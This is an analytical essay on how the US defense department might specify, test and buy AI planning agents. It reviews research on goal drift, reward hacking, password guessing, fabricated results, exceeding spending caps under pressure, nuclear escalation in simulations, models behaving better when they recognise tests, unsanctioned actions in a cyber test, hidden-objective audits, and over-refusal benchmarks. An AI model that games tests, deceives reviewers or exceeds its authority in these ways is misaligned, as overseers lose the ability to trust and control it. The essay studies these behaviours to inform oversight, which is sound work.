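Rerunning tests also takes staff. DoD's acquisition workforce is shrinking through retirements, buyouts and layoffs, and the legal comment *Governance as a “Blocker”* warns that this erodes oversight. A right of access is worth little if nobody has time to use it. When staff are short, an incident report is more useful than a benchmark score because it usually counts against the company that files it, and so needs less checking. However, a company may fail to file one.

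Another objection is that strict terms drive suppliers away. Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) calls DoD the federal government's biggest technology buyer, but frontier companies have plenty of other customers. In 2026, one company refused DoD's terms on use and eight accepted similar ones within about ten weeks, so DoD did not run out of suppliers. But "any lawful use" mainly requires a company to give up control over how its customer behaves. Companies might be more resistant to providing test access and training records, which would expose trade secrets and take up engineers' time.

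CCIA, the computer industry's association, objected in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) to the uncertainty that the appeals ruling creates for contractors. Other Industry Trade Associations (2026) had already filed a brief supporting Anthropic. A company can price a duty to report incidents within seven days much more easily than the risk that a disagreement over one clause will exclude it from the whole defense supply chain. Contractors would probably accept stricter assurance terms more readily if DoD promised to enforce them by withholding payment or ending the contract, and kept the supply chain laws for sabotage.

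## Can the wanted behavior be written down as a requirement?

A buyer can reject a bid, withhold payment or refuse a release only by citing a criterion the system has missed. A commander wants the brigade's agent to act within the commander's intent, meaning the operation's stated purpose and intended result, but testers cannot check a requirement worded that way. Supporters of quick fielding can wait for better criteria to emerge from use, but independent testers and contracting officers need them before fielding.

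### Measure, threshold and condition

An ordinary requirement has a quantity that testers can measure, a threshold for passing, and a condition under which the threshold applies. "The truck must reach 10 kilometers an hour on a 30 percent slope with a full load" contains all three. Two independent testers would reach the same verdict on the same truck, and an engineer could use the requirement to work out how powerful the engine must be.

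Program offices break top-level requirements into smaller ones that developers can build to. *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems* (Pomales and Charnetzki, 2025) gives DoD's testers a checklist for judging how well a program has done this for AI. Among other things, the smaller requirements should define how the system operates outside the model's safe bounds, what it logs, when its performance should prompt retraining and how to replace the model. The brigade's program could use nearly all of the checklist, but most of the items concern the engineering around the model, and none would help a sponsor specify which of two movement plans is better.

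Nobody can derive the design of a learned system from a written requirement. *Applying a Requirements-Focused Agile Management Approach for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) describes the trained model as "a learned specification derived from data". The buyer therefore has two specifications, the written one and the learned one, and has to run tests to find out where they differ.

Sponsors also rarely know the right thresholds in advance. *Requirements Nobody Wrote Down* (2026) reconstructs 95 requirements and criteria for a public-sector text-classification system. The project had formalized only 40 percent of them. Most had emerged after modeling began, from experiments, model outputs and integration. One civilian project is weak evidence about defense, but if the brigade's program followed the same pattern, much of what the staff cares about would become clear after the contract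 award.

Buying a commercial model partly avoids this problem, because the staff can try several models on old exercises before the sponsor fixes the requirement. But the sponsor may then set every threshold at whatever the available models achieve. It would be better to derive the tolerable rate of stranded convoys from the losses the brigade can withstand, and to use the trials to learn which conditions matter.

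Hegseth's criterion of "model objectivity" names a quality without saying how to measure it, so two honest evaluators could grade the same model in opposite ways. Mark Dalton, who directs technology policy at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, asked in its *Tech leader* what objectivity means "when assessing adversary intentions or recommending targeting priorities".

Armies deliberately leave the commander's intent loose. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* describes mission command as decentralized operations that subordinate leaders carry out, guided by that intent. A captain fills the gaps with training and doctrine that the commander shares, whereas an AI agent uses whatever it learned from its own training, which the commander has never seen.

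### What testers take for granted

The August 2026 study by Richard and colleagues helps explain why existing test methods do not supply the missing criterion. They went through their 240 test practices asking what each method presupposes about the system under test. They kept an assumption only if a method's description stated it or directly implied it, and they used about a dozen expert interviews to qualify the findings. Eight assumptions remained, in four groups:

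| Group | Assumption | What testers take for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Bounded behavior | They can divide the relevant behavior into classes and sample from each |
| Specifiability | Specifiable inputs | They know what the system will take in when they design the test |
| Specifiability | Fixed connections | The set of tools, databases and platforms is settled before deployment |
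| Stability | Repeatable behavior | Repeated runs are independent draws from one stable process |
| Stability | Current evidence | Results stay valid until somebody declares a change |
| Stability | Stable objectives | The objective stays the same from test design through execution |
| Composability | Predictable assembly | Components behave in the whole system much as they did alone |
| Supervisability | Effective operator | A person understands the system well enough, and has the authority and time, to stop it |

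They conclude that agents weaken all eight. They inferred this from the properties of agents and the descriptions of the methods, without testing any agent. They also acknowledge that practitioners may already handle some of these problems in ways that formal documents omit. The study therefore shows where the argument for an agent needs support, not that any particular agent fails.

The three assumptions about specifiability determine whether a sponsor can write a testable requirement at all.

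**Bounded behavior.** Testers can't try every input, so they group inputs that should produce the same kind of behavior, test one from each group and concentrate on the boundaries between groups. For a bridge that carries 40 tons, they might try vehicles of 39, 40 and 41 tons and use one light truck to represent the rest. This works if the inputs in a group produce the same kind of behavior and testers can judge each output by itself. But an agent acts in a sequence of steps, such as looking things up, calling tools and delegating tasks, and each step affects the next. With only five options at each of ten steps, there are almost ten million possible sequences. Similar requests may lead to very different sequences, and an acceptable final plan may hide a bad step, such as inventing a fuel report.

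**Specifiable inputs.** Testers normally choose a system's inputs, but an agent chooses some of its sources while it runs. The text it retrieves can act as an instruction as well as data, so a correctly formatted status report can still contain a sentence that redirects the agent. The agent's choices also make test results harder to interpret. Suppose testers supply a false map to see how much the agent's plans suffer, and the agent responds by querying fewer logistics feeds. If the plans get worse, either the map or the missing feeds could be the cause. Separating the two effects takes many runs and a record of everything the agent consulted.

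Interoperability testers start from a fixed list of the systems that will exchange data. When a new battalion joins the brigade, it brings its own reporting system, and the agent may begin to draw on that system the same day. The number of combinations to test grows quickly as tools are added. Ten tools have 45 pairs and 120 triples, while 15 tools have 105 pairs and 455 triples. The connections also determine what the agent can read and change, so adding one can extend the agent's authority even if no commander decided to extend it.

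### Two reassignments that look alike

To illustrate the first assumption, Richard and colleagues describe a system that proposes two reassignments. The first moves a maintenance unit between support areas. The second takes away the unit screening the main effort, which is the force with the operation's most important task, an hour before that force goes into action. A screening unit watches for the enemy and warns the force it protects, so the second reassignment would leave the main effort unscreened when it is most vulnerable.

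Suppose the brigade's agent proposes the same two moves. A tester sorting its output would put both in the same class, because each has a real unit, a valid destination and a road that can carry the vehicles. The tester then checks one move to represent the whole class. If the class contains 400 possible moves and four of them would strip the screen, a tester who checks one at random has a 1 percent chance of picking a dangerous one. Checking ten raises the chance to about 10 percent. The tester also has to recognize the danger, and one using a checklist of roads, loads and timings would pass all 400.

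Giving units with a security task their own class addresses this hazard, which is already known. It does not prevent a move that sends away the only engineers able to repair a bridge, or the fuel trucks that another battalion needs tonight. These moves are bad because of how they fit into the wider plan, which changes with every operation. Whoever writes the requirement has to specify such problems in advance, even though an experienced staff officer may recognize them immediately when they arise.

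### Three narrower requirements

Richard and colleagues derive ten narrow claims that an assurance case might support, in place of the broad claim that an agent works well. Three concern whether the wanted behavior can be specified: a bounded mission envelope, correctness judged over the whole sequence of actions, and executable constraints. Another three concern whether testers can detect a change in behavior, diagnose it and correct it. The remaining four concern groups of agents: whether confidence in the parts carries over to the whole, and whether testers can observe what the agents pass to each other, trace failures to their origin, and detect behavior that emerges only in the group.

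None of the ten establishes that a human can supervise the system. Richard and colleagues did not assess this because the evidence has to come from studies of human operators, which lay outside the practices they reviewed. Assessing it also requires a baseline for the agent's behavior, since nobody can judge whether officers trust an agent too much without knowing how reliable it is. This gap is a problem for the brigade because its main safeguard is an officer reading each plan.

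**A mission envelope** defines the role and conditions in which the brigade may rely on the agent. The idea comes from automated driving, where developers declare the roads, weather and speeds a car is designed for and then sample their tests from that declared range. A sponsor might write:

> The agent proposes road movements for the brigade's own units, inside the brigade's area, up to 48 hours ahead, using status reports less than six hours old. It returns any other request to the staff.

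Testers can sample plans inside these limits and check that the agent hands back requests outside them. But both reassignments fall inside the limits. Battlefield conditions are also harder to declare than road conditions, because an enemy works to change them. For example, a forged status report that is ten minutes old satisfies the six-hour limit.

**A rule on sequences** covers how the agent arrives at a plan. Standard templates help with the wording. Peng, Heyn and Horkoff (2025), in *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements*, tried three of them on information from the documentation of models and datasets, and found that engineers could turn such material into structured requirements. One template, EARS, pairs a trigger with a response:

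> When a proposed move would end a unit's assigned task early, the agent shall read the current operations order and then either name a relief that arrives before the unit leaves or mark the gap for the reviewing officer.

The measure could be the share of such moves where the log shows these steps in this order. The threshold might be 99 percent, and the condition might be 1,000 moves from past exercises with a quarter of the status reports missing. An agent that removed the screen without naming a relief or marking the gap would break the rule, no matter how persuasively it described the plan. But an agent could follow every step and still name a relief too weak for the job.

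Somebody also has to read a thousand logs, and Richard and colleagues cite discouraging results from using another language model as the judge. In one benchmark, no judge performed well on every type of task. Verdicts also changed when testers reworded the scoring instructions without changing their meaning. When experimenters altered an agent's written reasoning but not its actions, the judges' false-positive rates rose by up to 90 percent. Richard and colleagues would use such judges for exploration and triage, but not for certification. A program can partly avoid this problem by basing its rules on recorded actions, such as opening the order, which ordinary software can check.

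**An executable constraint** is a formal rule that software outside the model applies to each proposed action before the action takes effect. Let *T* be the time at which the main effort goes into action and *t* the time at which a unit would leave its task:

> Block the move if the unit's task is "screen" or "guard", *t* falls between *T* − 2 hours and *T* + 2 hours, and no other unit has taken over the task by *t*.

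The check runs on every plan, so testers don't need to estimate how often the model obeys the rule. They test the checker, which is a few lines of conventional code. If the program can only give the rule to the model as an instruction, it has to accept some chance of a violation. Testers would then need about 600 runs without a violation to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the agent breaks the rule in fewer than one run in 200.

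The checker relies on complete and accurate data. If whoever wrote the order mentioned the screening task in a paragraph but left the task field blank, the checker allows the move. The rule also covers only one hazard that somebody foresaw, and it blocks a commander who wants to accept the risk, so it needs an override and a record of who used it. More generally, Richard and colleagues point out that a mission goal in ordinary language is less specific than the property a checker has to prove. They would therefore use the method to enforce the limits of the envelope rather than try to formalize the whole mission.

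A program can gather all of this into what *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) calls an executable specification, a set of reference problems, scoring rules and thresholds that the team keeps under version control and runs throughout the system's life. The contract can then refer to a test suite as well as to prose requirements, though the program should withhold some of the problems from suppliers.

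### Which orders the agent should decline

All these requirements assume the agent should pursue the commander's intent. But a model also reflects its maker's choices, most visibly when it refuses a request. NSPM-11's definition of steerability does not specify who sets the objectives.

DoD and a vendor may disagree about whether a model's refusal is a failure. In a March 2026 CNBC interview quoted in Gizmodo's *The Pentagon Claims That Anthropic's 'Soul' Creates a Supply-Chain Risk*, Under Secretary Emil Michael objected to a company having "a different policy preference that is baked into the model". On that view, a refusal that the commander did not ask for is a failure of steerability. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei had offered in February to keep serving DoD "with our two requested safeguards in place", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon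 Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*. Those safeguards were limits on use, but a company that wants such limits may well think a model that refuses to cross them is working properly.

The log of a refusal shows a request and no plan, whether the refusal was a defect or the wanted behavior. Suppose one officer asks the brigade's agent to move ammunition to a forward battery at night, and another asks it to hide ammunition trucks among marked ambulances so that the enemy will hold fire. Refusing the first request is a defect, but any commander should want the agent to refuse the second, because the law of war forbids using ambulances as cover. If the requirement does not mention refusals, testers are left to score both according to their own opinions.

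Published military benchmarks test only one side of this. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) turned the law of war, the rules of engagement and DoD's ethics regulation into 519 multiple-choice questions and put them to 21 models. It scored every refusal as a failure and counted any reply that matched none of the offered answers as a refusal, so a formatting error could count too. Refusals were rare but tended to concentrate on high-consequence subjects, such as when troops may engage and how they must treat detainees. Claude 3.5 Haiku and LLaMA 3 8B, both small and now old models, refused some questions about weapons control, apparently because of terms like "engage".

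*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) reports much higher rates. Across 34 models, outright rejections ran as high as 98.2 percent on questions written by veterans of the US Army and special forces. The paper argues for deeper military training of models to reach zero refusals. The two benchmarks used different questions and different sets of models, so the contrast mainly shows that a refusal rate is hard to interpret without knowing which requests were tested. Both also count refusals only on requests that should be answered, so a model that would comply with an unlawful request, such as the ambulance convoy example, could still get a perfect refusal score on each. Zero refusals is a sensible target for a list of lawful requests, but it would be dangerous to apply it to everything an officer might type.

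In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing contracts for the whole federal government, drafted a contract clause restricting refusals. Its *Proposed Government AI System Terms and Conditions* provided that the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" on the basis of the supplier's "discretionary policies". Ward & Berry's *Navigating the GSA's Proposed AI Procurement Clause* objected that "discretionary policies" was unclear and that safety behavior from training is hard to separate out or disable. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* noted that suppliers would not have had to retrain the model or alter its weights to comply. The clause might therefore have applied to a refusal by a filter but not to the same refusal by the model, although the user could not tell them apart. According to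 Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, GSA dropped the rule in June and limited the government's license to the purposes and scope of work in each contract.

A better requirement would sort requests by content and ignore where a refusal comes from. The sponsor, with military lawyers, could list the kinds of request the agent must carry out and the kinds it must decline and report to an officer. Testers could then allow, for example, one refusal in 500 lawful requests and no plan for any of 200 unlawful ones. They would vary the wording so that a word like "engage" does not decide the result.

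Some requests fit neither list. One question in *ARMOR 2025* concerns an attack likely to kill 15 civilians. The correct answer allows the attack only if the expected harm is not excessive in relation to the military advantage, and only with feasible precautions. The law sets no numerical threshold for "excessive", so the agent should refer such a request to a named person. The best models reach 95.4 percent accuracy on the benchmark, but a model that picks the right answer from three options may still fail to apply the rule when nobody has asked about it.

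If the lists are in the request for proposals, a supplier that objects to them can decline to bid. The lists cannot keep a buyer from changing its mind, as DoD did with Anthropic. Congress may give sponsors another reason to write the lists. The House committee's defense bill would have DoD extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute calls this a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The brigade's agent plans movements, so it could come under the directive for the first time.

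### When narrow claims would be enough

The framework by Kapusta and colleagues requires confidence in a broad claim about the whole system. Richard and colleagues find that the documented record supports only narrow claims about agents, and only once the methods mature. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the broad claim applies only within the system's defined scope, which tight operating limits can make quite small, and Kapusta and colleagues accept that some risk will remain. But someone still has to argue that an agent that meets every listed requirement will not do something unacceptable that the requirements don't cover.

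An exercise could test that argument. The program would write its envelope, sequence rules and constraints beforehand. Independent officers would then look for unacceptable plans among everything the agent proposed, without knowing which plans had passed the checks. Any unacceptable plan that passed every check would count against the narrow claims. The same officers should also grade plans from a staff working without the agent, since people strip screens by mistake too. The official who approves fielding would still have to decide how many bad plans are tolerable, because Richard and colleagues address only what testers can characterize.

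The variety of the failures matters as well as their number. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) treats specifying every requirement in advance as unrealistic and proposes using each counterexample to revise the requirements. If that works, new kinds of failure should become rare. Under the standard Good-Turing estimate, the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is roughly the share of failures so far that are the only one of their kind. If 20 of 40 unacceptable plans were the only one of their kind, that chance would be about 50 percent, and the list of requirements would be far from complete. If only two were, the chance would be about 5 percent, at least under the conditions of the exercise.

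Richard and colleagues report no trial of this sort, and many of the methods they discuss have never been validated in command and control. Narrow claims are probably enough to justify buying the agent for exercises, where a bad plan wastes a few hours. For real movements, the reviewing officers have to catch whatever the checks miss. The program should therefore mix bad plans in with the good ones and measure how many the officers reject and how quickly.

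## Can evidence about a model's goals support a decision to buy or field it?

If training has led the brigade's agent to pursue its reviewers' approval, its bad plans will tend to be the ones those reviewers overlook, so relying on them to catch what written checks miss can fail badly. A buyer therefore wants evidence about the agent's goals. Suppliers now publish a good deal of this evidence, but it provides much stronger grounds for rejecting a system than for approving one.

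### What a buyer might claim

An objective, for this purpose, is whatever best explains a model's choices across many situations. The word implies nothing about whether the model wants anything. A buyer might hope to support any of three claims about the brigade's agent:

- **The test claim:** the agent did not pursue a wrong objective in these tests.
- **The use claim:** it is unlikely to pursue one in this brigade, doing this work.
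- **The absence claim:** it has no such objective.

Logs are nearly enough to establish the test claim, provided testers can recognize when a wrong objective affects a plan. The use claim also needs an argument that the brigade's work resembles the tests, including in the pressures on the staff. The absence claim covers situations nobody has tried, and behavior alone cannot establish it because agents with different objectives can act alike on every test.

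| Evidence | Claim it helps most | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioral tests | Test claim | Other situations may bring out other behavior |
| Incident history | Use claim | Other customers' work may differ, and some incidents go unnoticed |
| Training records | Use claim | They show what the developer rewarded, and the model may have learned something else |
| Interpretability (reading a model's internal processing) | Test claim, with some help on absence | The readings can be wrong or incomplete |
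| Audits with access to weights and training data | Absence claim | An audit that finds nothing may have missed something |

### Goals under pressure

A model can keep to its goal in one test and lose it in a slightly different one. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, had models manage a fictional hedge fund's stocks. The standing instructions set profit as the goal, while news and messages from stakeholders pushed the model toward cutting emissions. At each step they measured drift as

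> drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (*S* − *M*) / *T*

where *S* is the money in stocks that serve the assigned goal, *M* is the money in stocks that serve the competing goal, and *T* is the total budget. If the model has invested everything, drift is simply the share of the money serving the wrong goal. A portfolio split 70 to 30 in favor of profit has a drift of 0.3.

Over 30 steps, every model except the old GPT-4o-mini showed zero or near-zero goal drift. Menon and colleagues then had the newer models take over a portfolio that GPT-4o-mini had already let drift. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift across all the experiments.

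These are small experiments, with ten runs per setup, on models that suppliers have since replaced. In a second setting, an emergency room queue, the results depended heavily on the environment. Some of the drift also came from vague instructions. When the instructions said explicitly that the budget included stocks already held, GPT-5-mini returned to the goal every time, which it had not done before. A simple obedience test could not identify the models that would drift. Qwen3-235B followed standing instructions over a contradictory user message more often than most models, yet it was among those that inherited the drift.

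The takeover experiment is close to what will happen in the brigade, where a replacement model inherits the agent's planning history, including any habits its predecessor left there. If the old model had begun to favor plans that officers approve quickly, the new one might continue the pattern. Testers who start each run with an empty memory would miss this, so some runs should start from a deliberately flawed history. Richard and colleagues also want the armed forces to look for goal drift after fielding, since some evidence can come only from service.

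Demanding targets also create pressure. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), agents run businesses in a simulated coffee market. When they were simply maximizing income, none traded with or even messaged a rival roaster. In the benchmark's pressure test, agents are therefore given a target higher than any model had reached without a target, such as $20,000 in revenue, and are told they will be replaced if they miss it. This design is worth copying because an agent that cannot meet its target honestly has to report failure or break a rule. For the brigade, testers could demand that three battalions cross a river by dawn when the bridges can carry only two.

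In *EAIR* (2026), teams of agents dealt with customers and could pay them compensation. Each agent could approve up to $20 on its own, and the quarterly cap was $40. Ten models each played three episodes under mild pressure to meet service targets and three under strong pressure. The teams exceeded the cap in 48 of the 60 episodes. Average payments rose from $62.83 under mild pressure to $71.96 under strong pressure, but the share of service targets met was 7.3 percent in both.

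It is hard to say how much of this the pressure caused, because the experiment had no condition without pressure and the strong-pressure version changed the wording, the dashboard and the manager's warnings at once. In 47 of the 48 violations, the team exceeded the cap through payments that individual agents were allowed to make. These violations might reflect a wrong objective, or only that nobody was tracking the total.

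Pressure can also come from an agent's working conditions. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) reports that longer tasks and unreliable tools were enough to make agents meet fewer constraints. In travel planning, compliance fell more for users' explicit requirements than for common-sense ones, so an itinerary could look feasible while ignoring what the traveler had asked for. A military movement plan with the same fault could have a sensible route and timings but use a road the commander had ruled out.

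### Escalation in simulated crises

Crisis simulations come closer to testing military judgment, though they cover nuclear strategy rather than route planning. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led opposing nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides simultaneously chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. No model chose accommodation or withdrawal in 329 turns, and at most they reduced the level of violence.

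Deadlines changed the models' behavior sharply. Claude won all its open-ended games but only a third of its games with deadlines. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games but three quarters of its games with deadlines. One model that had seemed passive became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it faced defeat by a deadline. Only 12 of the games had deadlines, so the win rates are rough, but a tester who ran only the open-ended games would still have misjudged at least one model.

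In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) chose sample size over depth. They gave eight models 151 scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and asked each version five times with the answers in random order, which produced about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, and nearly all of GLM's were threats. Gemini chose no escalation more often than any other model (58 percent) but also chose nuclear use most often (1.9 percent). A buyer who wants a cautious model would have to decide which of these measures matters.

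All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. Sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised a nuclear strike as a possible response increased the nuclear share for three of the eight models. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same nine-round history between two fictional nations and varied only the language. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

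These experiments can support a limited claim about use, such as how often a model recommends a dangerous option under stated conditions. Since the scenarios have no correct answers, a sponsor would still have to decide what rate is tolerable. The experiments do not show that a model has an aggressive objective, because a choice that changes when the question is repeated or asked in another language does not fit a stable objective of any kind. Jensen and colleagues attribute a tendency to a model only if it persists across changes that should not affect the answer, and a buyer could adopt the same rule.

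### Looking for an objective nobody declared

Unlike these tests, which all began with a particular worry, an alignment audit searches for whatever objectives a model may have. The best-known trial is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues. They trained a model to do whatever it had learned that reward models favor, reward models being the automatic graders that score a language model's answers during training. Four teams that did not know the objective then investigated the model. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send queries and did not find it.

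The planted objective is close to the one that worries the brigade, except that it involves an automatic grader instead of a hurried officer. But one game with one model cannot show how much of the result came from the teams' access and how much from their skill. The teams also had good reason to think there was something to find, and a buyer's auditors would not. If those auditors found nothing, they would need to know how often auditors like them miss a problem that is there.

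*AuditBench* (2026) offers a way to estimate that. It has 56 models with planted behaviors, all trained not to confess them, and an AI investigator that can use different sets of tools. The investigator did best with tools that need only queries to the model, especially those that use other models to generate varied prompts. Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but tools that worked well alone often did not help the investigator. These results make the lesson of the 2025 game less clear. Weights and training data are worth asking for in the contract, but a program needs people who can use them, and it can still find hidden behaviors without them.

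Behaviors taught through synthetic documents were easier to find than those taught through demonstrations, and stronger training against detection made behaviors harder to find. A success rate measured on one kind of planted behavior therefore may not apply to another, or to an objective that arose by accident.

### What a supplier can now offer

Frontier companies publish a system card with each major model, describing its tests and known faults. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, shows how much a buyer could request from any supplier. (Given its dispute with Anthropic, DoD is unlikely to buy this one.)

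For its behavioral audit, Anthropic ran about 4,100 sessions on each model, based on some 2,100 mostly handwritten scenarios. One AI model played the investigator and another scored the results on several dozen measures. Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse overall than Anthropic's Opus 5 and better than the earlier Mythos 5. Anthropic says the scores are useful mainly for comparing models, and it lists blind spots that include very long tasks, work alongside other agents, and languages other than English. The first of these would apply to an agent that keeps months of planning history.

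The scores also measure alignment with Anthropic's intentions. One measure counts violations of the company's "constitution", its statement of how Claude should behave, and another treats willing help with conventional military weapons as misuse. DoD could use the method but would need to score agents against its own lists of what they must do and must decline.

The training review may be the most useful part for a buyer, because no outside test could replace it. Anthropic found that some computer-use tasks had rewarded the model for guessing passwords, and that this behavior had spread to other tasks. It judged that about half of its computer-use training environments either rewarded such shortcuts or made them possible, and withdrew those environments from future training. In a large set of coding tasks, the model earned reward by cheating in about 0.06 percent of episodes, compared with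 0.12 to 0.44 percent for earlier models. The model attempted to cheat far more often than it earned reward for cheating, in roughly 20 percent of episodes on the tasks where Anthropic could compare models.

Anthropic used an interpretability tool that turns a model's internal activity at a given word into a short English description. In one session, the model could not run code but reported that its second strategy had won "decisively" in its runs. The tool described the passage as a made-up account of an experiment. A staff officer reading that an agent had "confirmed" a fuel report would want such a tool to check that claim. But these descriptions came from an early version of the model, mostly on transcripts that monitors had already flagged, so they show that the fault exists but not how common it is.

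Anthropic gave incident history more weight than any of this in its overall judgment. Its *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions, which affected real people and organizations. The institute had enabled internet access, as was standard in its cyber testing at the time, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic deploys with its general-release models. Anthropic cited such incidents when it raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It acknowledged that outside evaluators, not its own evaluations, had caught them.

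Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assembles this kind of evidence into something like an assurance case. One of its claims is that severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment is "very unlikely". Four supporting claims draw on experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, how Anthropic trained the models in question, and the results of the alignment assessment. The "very unlikely" claim is about as close as a supplier comes to claiming that misalignment is absent, but it is still a statement of probability. The report makes a separate claim about misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, and it lists as a limitation that this kind may be harder to find than Anthropic expects. The brigade would care most about this kind, because hurried review is one such context.

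System cards soon need replacing. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version on November 9, ten weeks after the last. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards in detail, tentatively agreed that the misalignment risk was still low. But *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also described the company's marginal risk judgments as "a function of vibes", meaning that Anthropic collects a lot of data and then decides how it feels about them. A purchasing gate would instead need a threshold set in advance.

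### Why a pass counts for less than a failure

Leading models often recognize tests, so a clean result is weaker evidence than a bad one. How much weaker depends on how far recognition changes behavior, which suppliers seldom report. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's internal readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43 percent of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 35 percent of those for Mythos 5.1. It criticizes Anthropic for giving little indication of whether awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much.

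*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), an outside experiment, measured the effect using a task that tempts a model to take a forbidden shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt mentioned that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behavior. Fable 5.1's rates were 57 and 53 percent. The experiment took a couple of days and used one artificial task, and peralice calls it "very tentative". If the result holds up, an obvious test would underestimate the newer model's rate by a factor of about five.

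A small calculation shows what this does to a purchase. Let officials begin with a 10 percent chance that the brigade's agent is badly aligned, meaning that it pursues approval at the commander's expense. They have a test that a well-aligned agent passes 99 percent of the time and a badly aligned one passes 80 percent of the time. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds, here 1 to 9, by the ratio of the probabilities of the result under the two hypotheses:

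After a pass, the odds are (1/9) × (0.80/0.99) ≈ 0.09, a probability of about 8 percent. After a failure, the odds are (1/9) × (0.20/0.01) ≈ 2.2, a probability of about 69 percent.

More passes help much only if they are independent. Ten independent passes would bring the probability that the agent is badly aligned down to about 1.3 percent. But suppose that 70 percent of badly aligned agents recognize this kind of test and always pass it, while the other 30 percent pass a third of the time. A badly aligned agent still has an 80 percent chance of passing once, but ten passes now leave the probability at about 8 percent. This test will never catch almost all of the badly aligned agents that remain, so officials need a different test.

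A failure is such strong evidence of misalignment only because well-aligned agents rarely fail. If ambiguous orders made them fail 10 percent of the time, a failure would raise the probability of misalignment to only 18 percent. Testers should therefore repeat a failed run with clearer instructions before anyone acts on the failure, as the GPT-5-mini result suggests.

### Rejection, limits and approval

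Officials need to know what is at stake to see which decisions the test can change. In a hypothetical example with invented units, the agent provides a benefit of 1 if it only proposes moves and 2 if it can also issue orders. A badly aligned agent would do 5 units of harm in the limited role, where officers catch most of its bad plans, and 100 if it can issue orders. The expected value of each role is its benefit minus the probability of bad alignment times the harm.

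| | Chance of bad alignment | Value if it proposes moves | Value if it issues orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 10% | +0.5 | −8.0 |
| After a pass | 8% | +0.6 | −6.2 |
| After a failure | 69% | −2.4 | −67.0 |

Only a failure changes the decision. If the agent passes, officials can let it propose moves, which they would have done anyway, but they still shouldn't let it issue orders. If it fails, it is no longer worth having even in that limited role.

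Evidence like this can therefore justify rejecting a bid, refusing an update, or withdrawing a task from an agent already in use. It can also justify limits that match the failure. For example, an agent that breaks rules only when its target is out of reach might still be used for routine work but not in emergencies. A program can also make a pass a condition of purchase, as long as nobody treats the pass as proof. The evidence cannot support approval for any task the brigade may later think of, because that would require something close to the absence claim.

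A better test could change that. In this example, the agent would be worth trusting with orders only if the chance that it was badly aligned, given that it passed, were below 2 percent. A single test would bring the chance below that level if it caught more than about 82 percent of badly aligned agents, instead of 20 percent.

Procurement gates based mainly on bad findings have side effects. A supplier that publishes its model's faults may lose to one that never looked for them, so DoD should run the same tests on every bidder rather than only compare system cards. A supplier can also train a model until it passes, which makes badly aligned models more likely to pass without necessarily changing their goals. Anthropic says its assessments do not reuse the prompts, tools or detailed scenarios from training, except where marked. A buyer could require every bidder to certify the same.

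### Limiting authority instead

Officials may not need to know the agent's goals. Commanders can't read a new lieutenant's mind either, so they assign small jobs and check the work. If the agent can only propose moves, and separate software blocks the worst of them, the harm it can do is limited whatever its goals. Officials could then spend their money on those limits, which ordinary testers know how to check.

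This is the better policy for most early uses, and the table supports it, since the agent was worth having in the limited role before anyone tested its alignment. But the policy works only if the limits hold. In *EAIR*, each agent had a spending limit, yet the teams still exceeded the total cap in four out of five episodes. A brigade's agents could similarly strip a sector of fuel through small transfers that each followed the rules. The other main limit is the officer's approval, which an approval-seeking agent is practiced at getting.

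Anthropic's *Risk Report* says catastrophic harm from known misalignment is "likely" to be mitigated, but harm from unknown, pervasive misalignment is only "somewhat likely" to be. This reflects the difficulty of designing limits on an agent without knowing what they have to stop. Limits also remove much of what DoD hopes to gain from agents, and commanders will want to loosen them once the agent has produced good plans for a few months.

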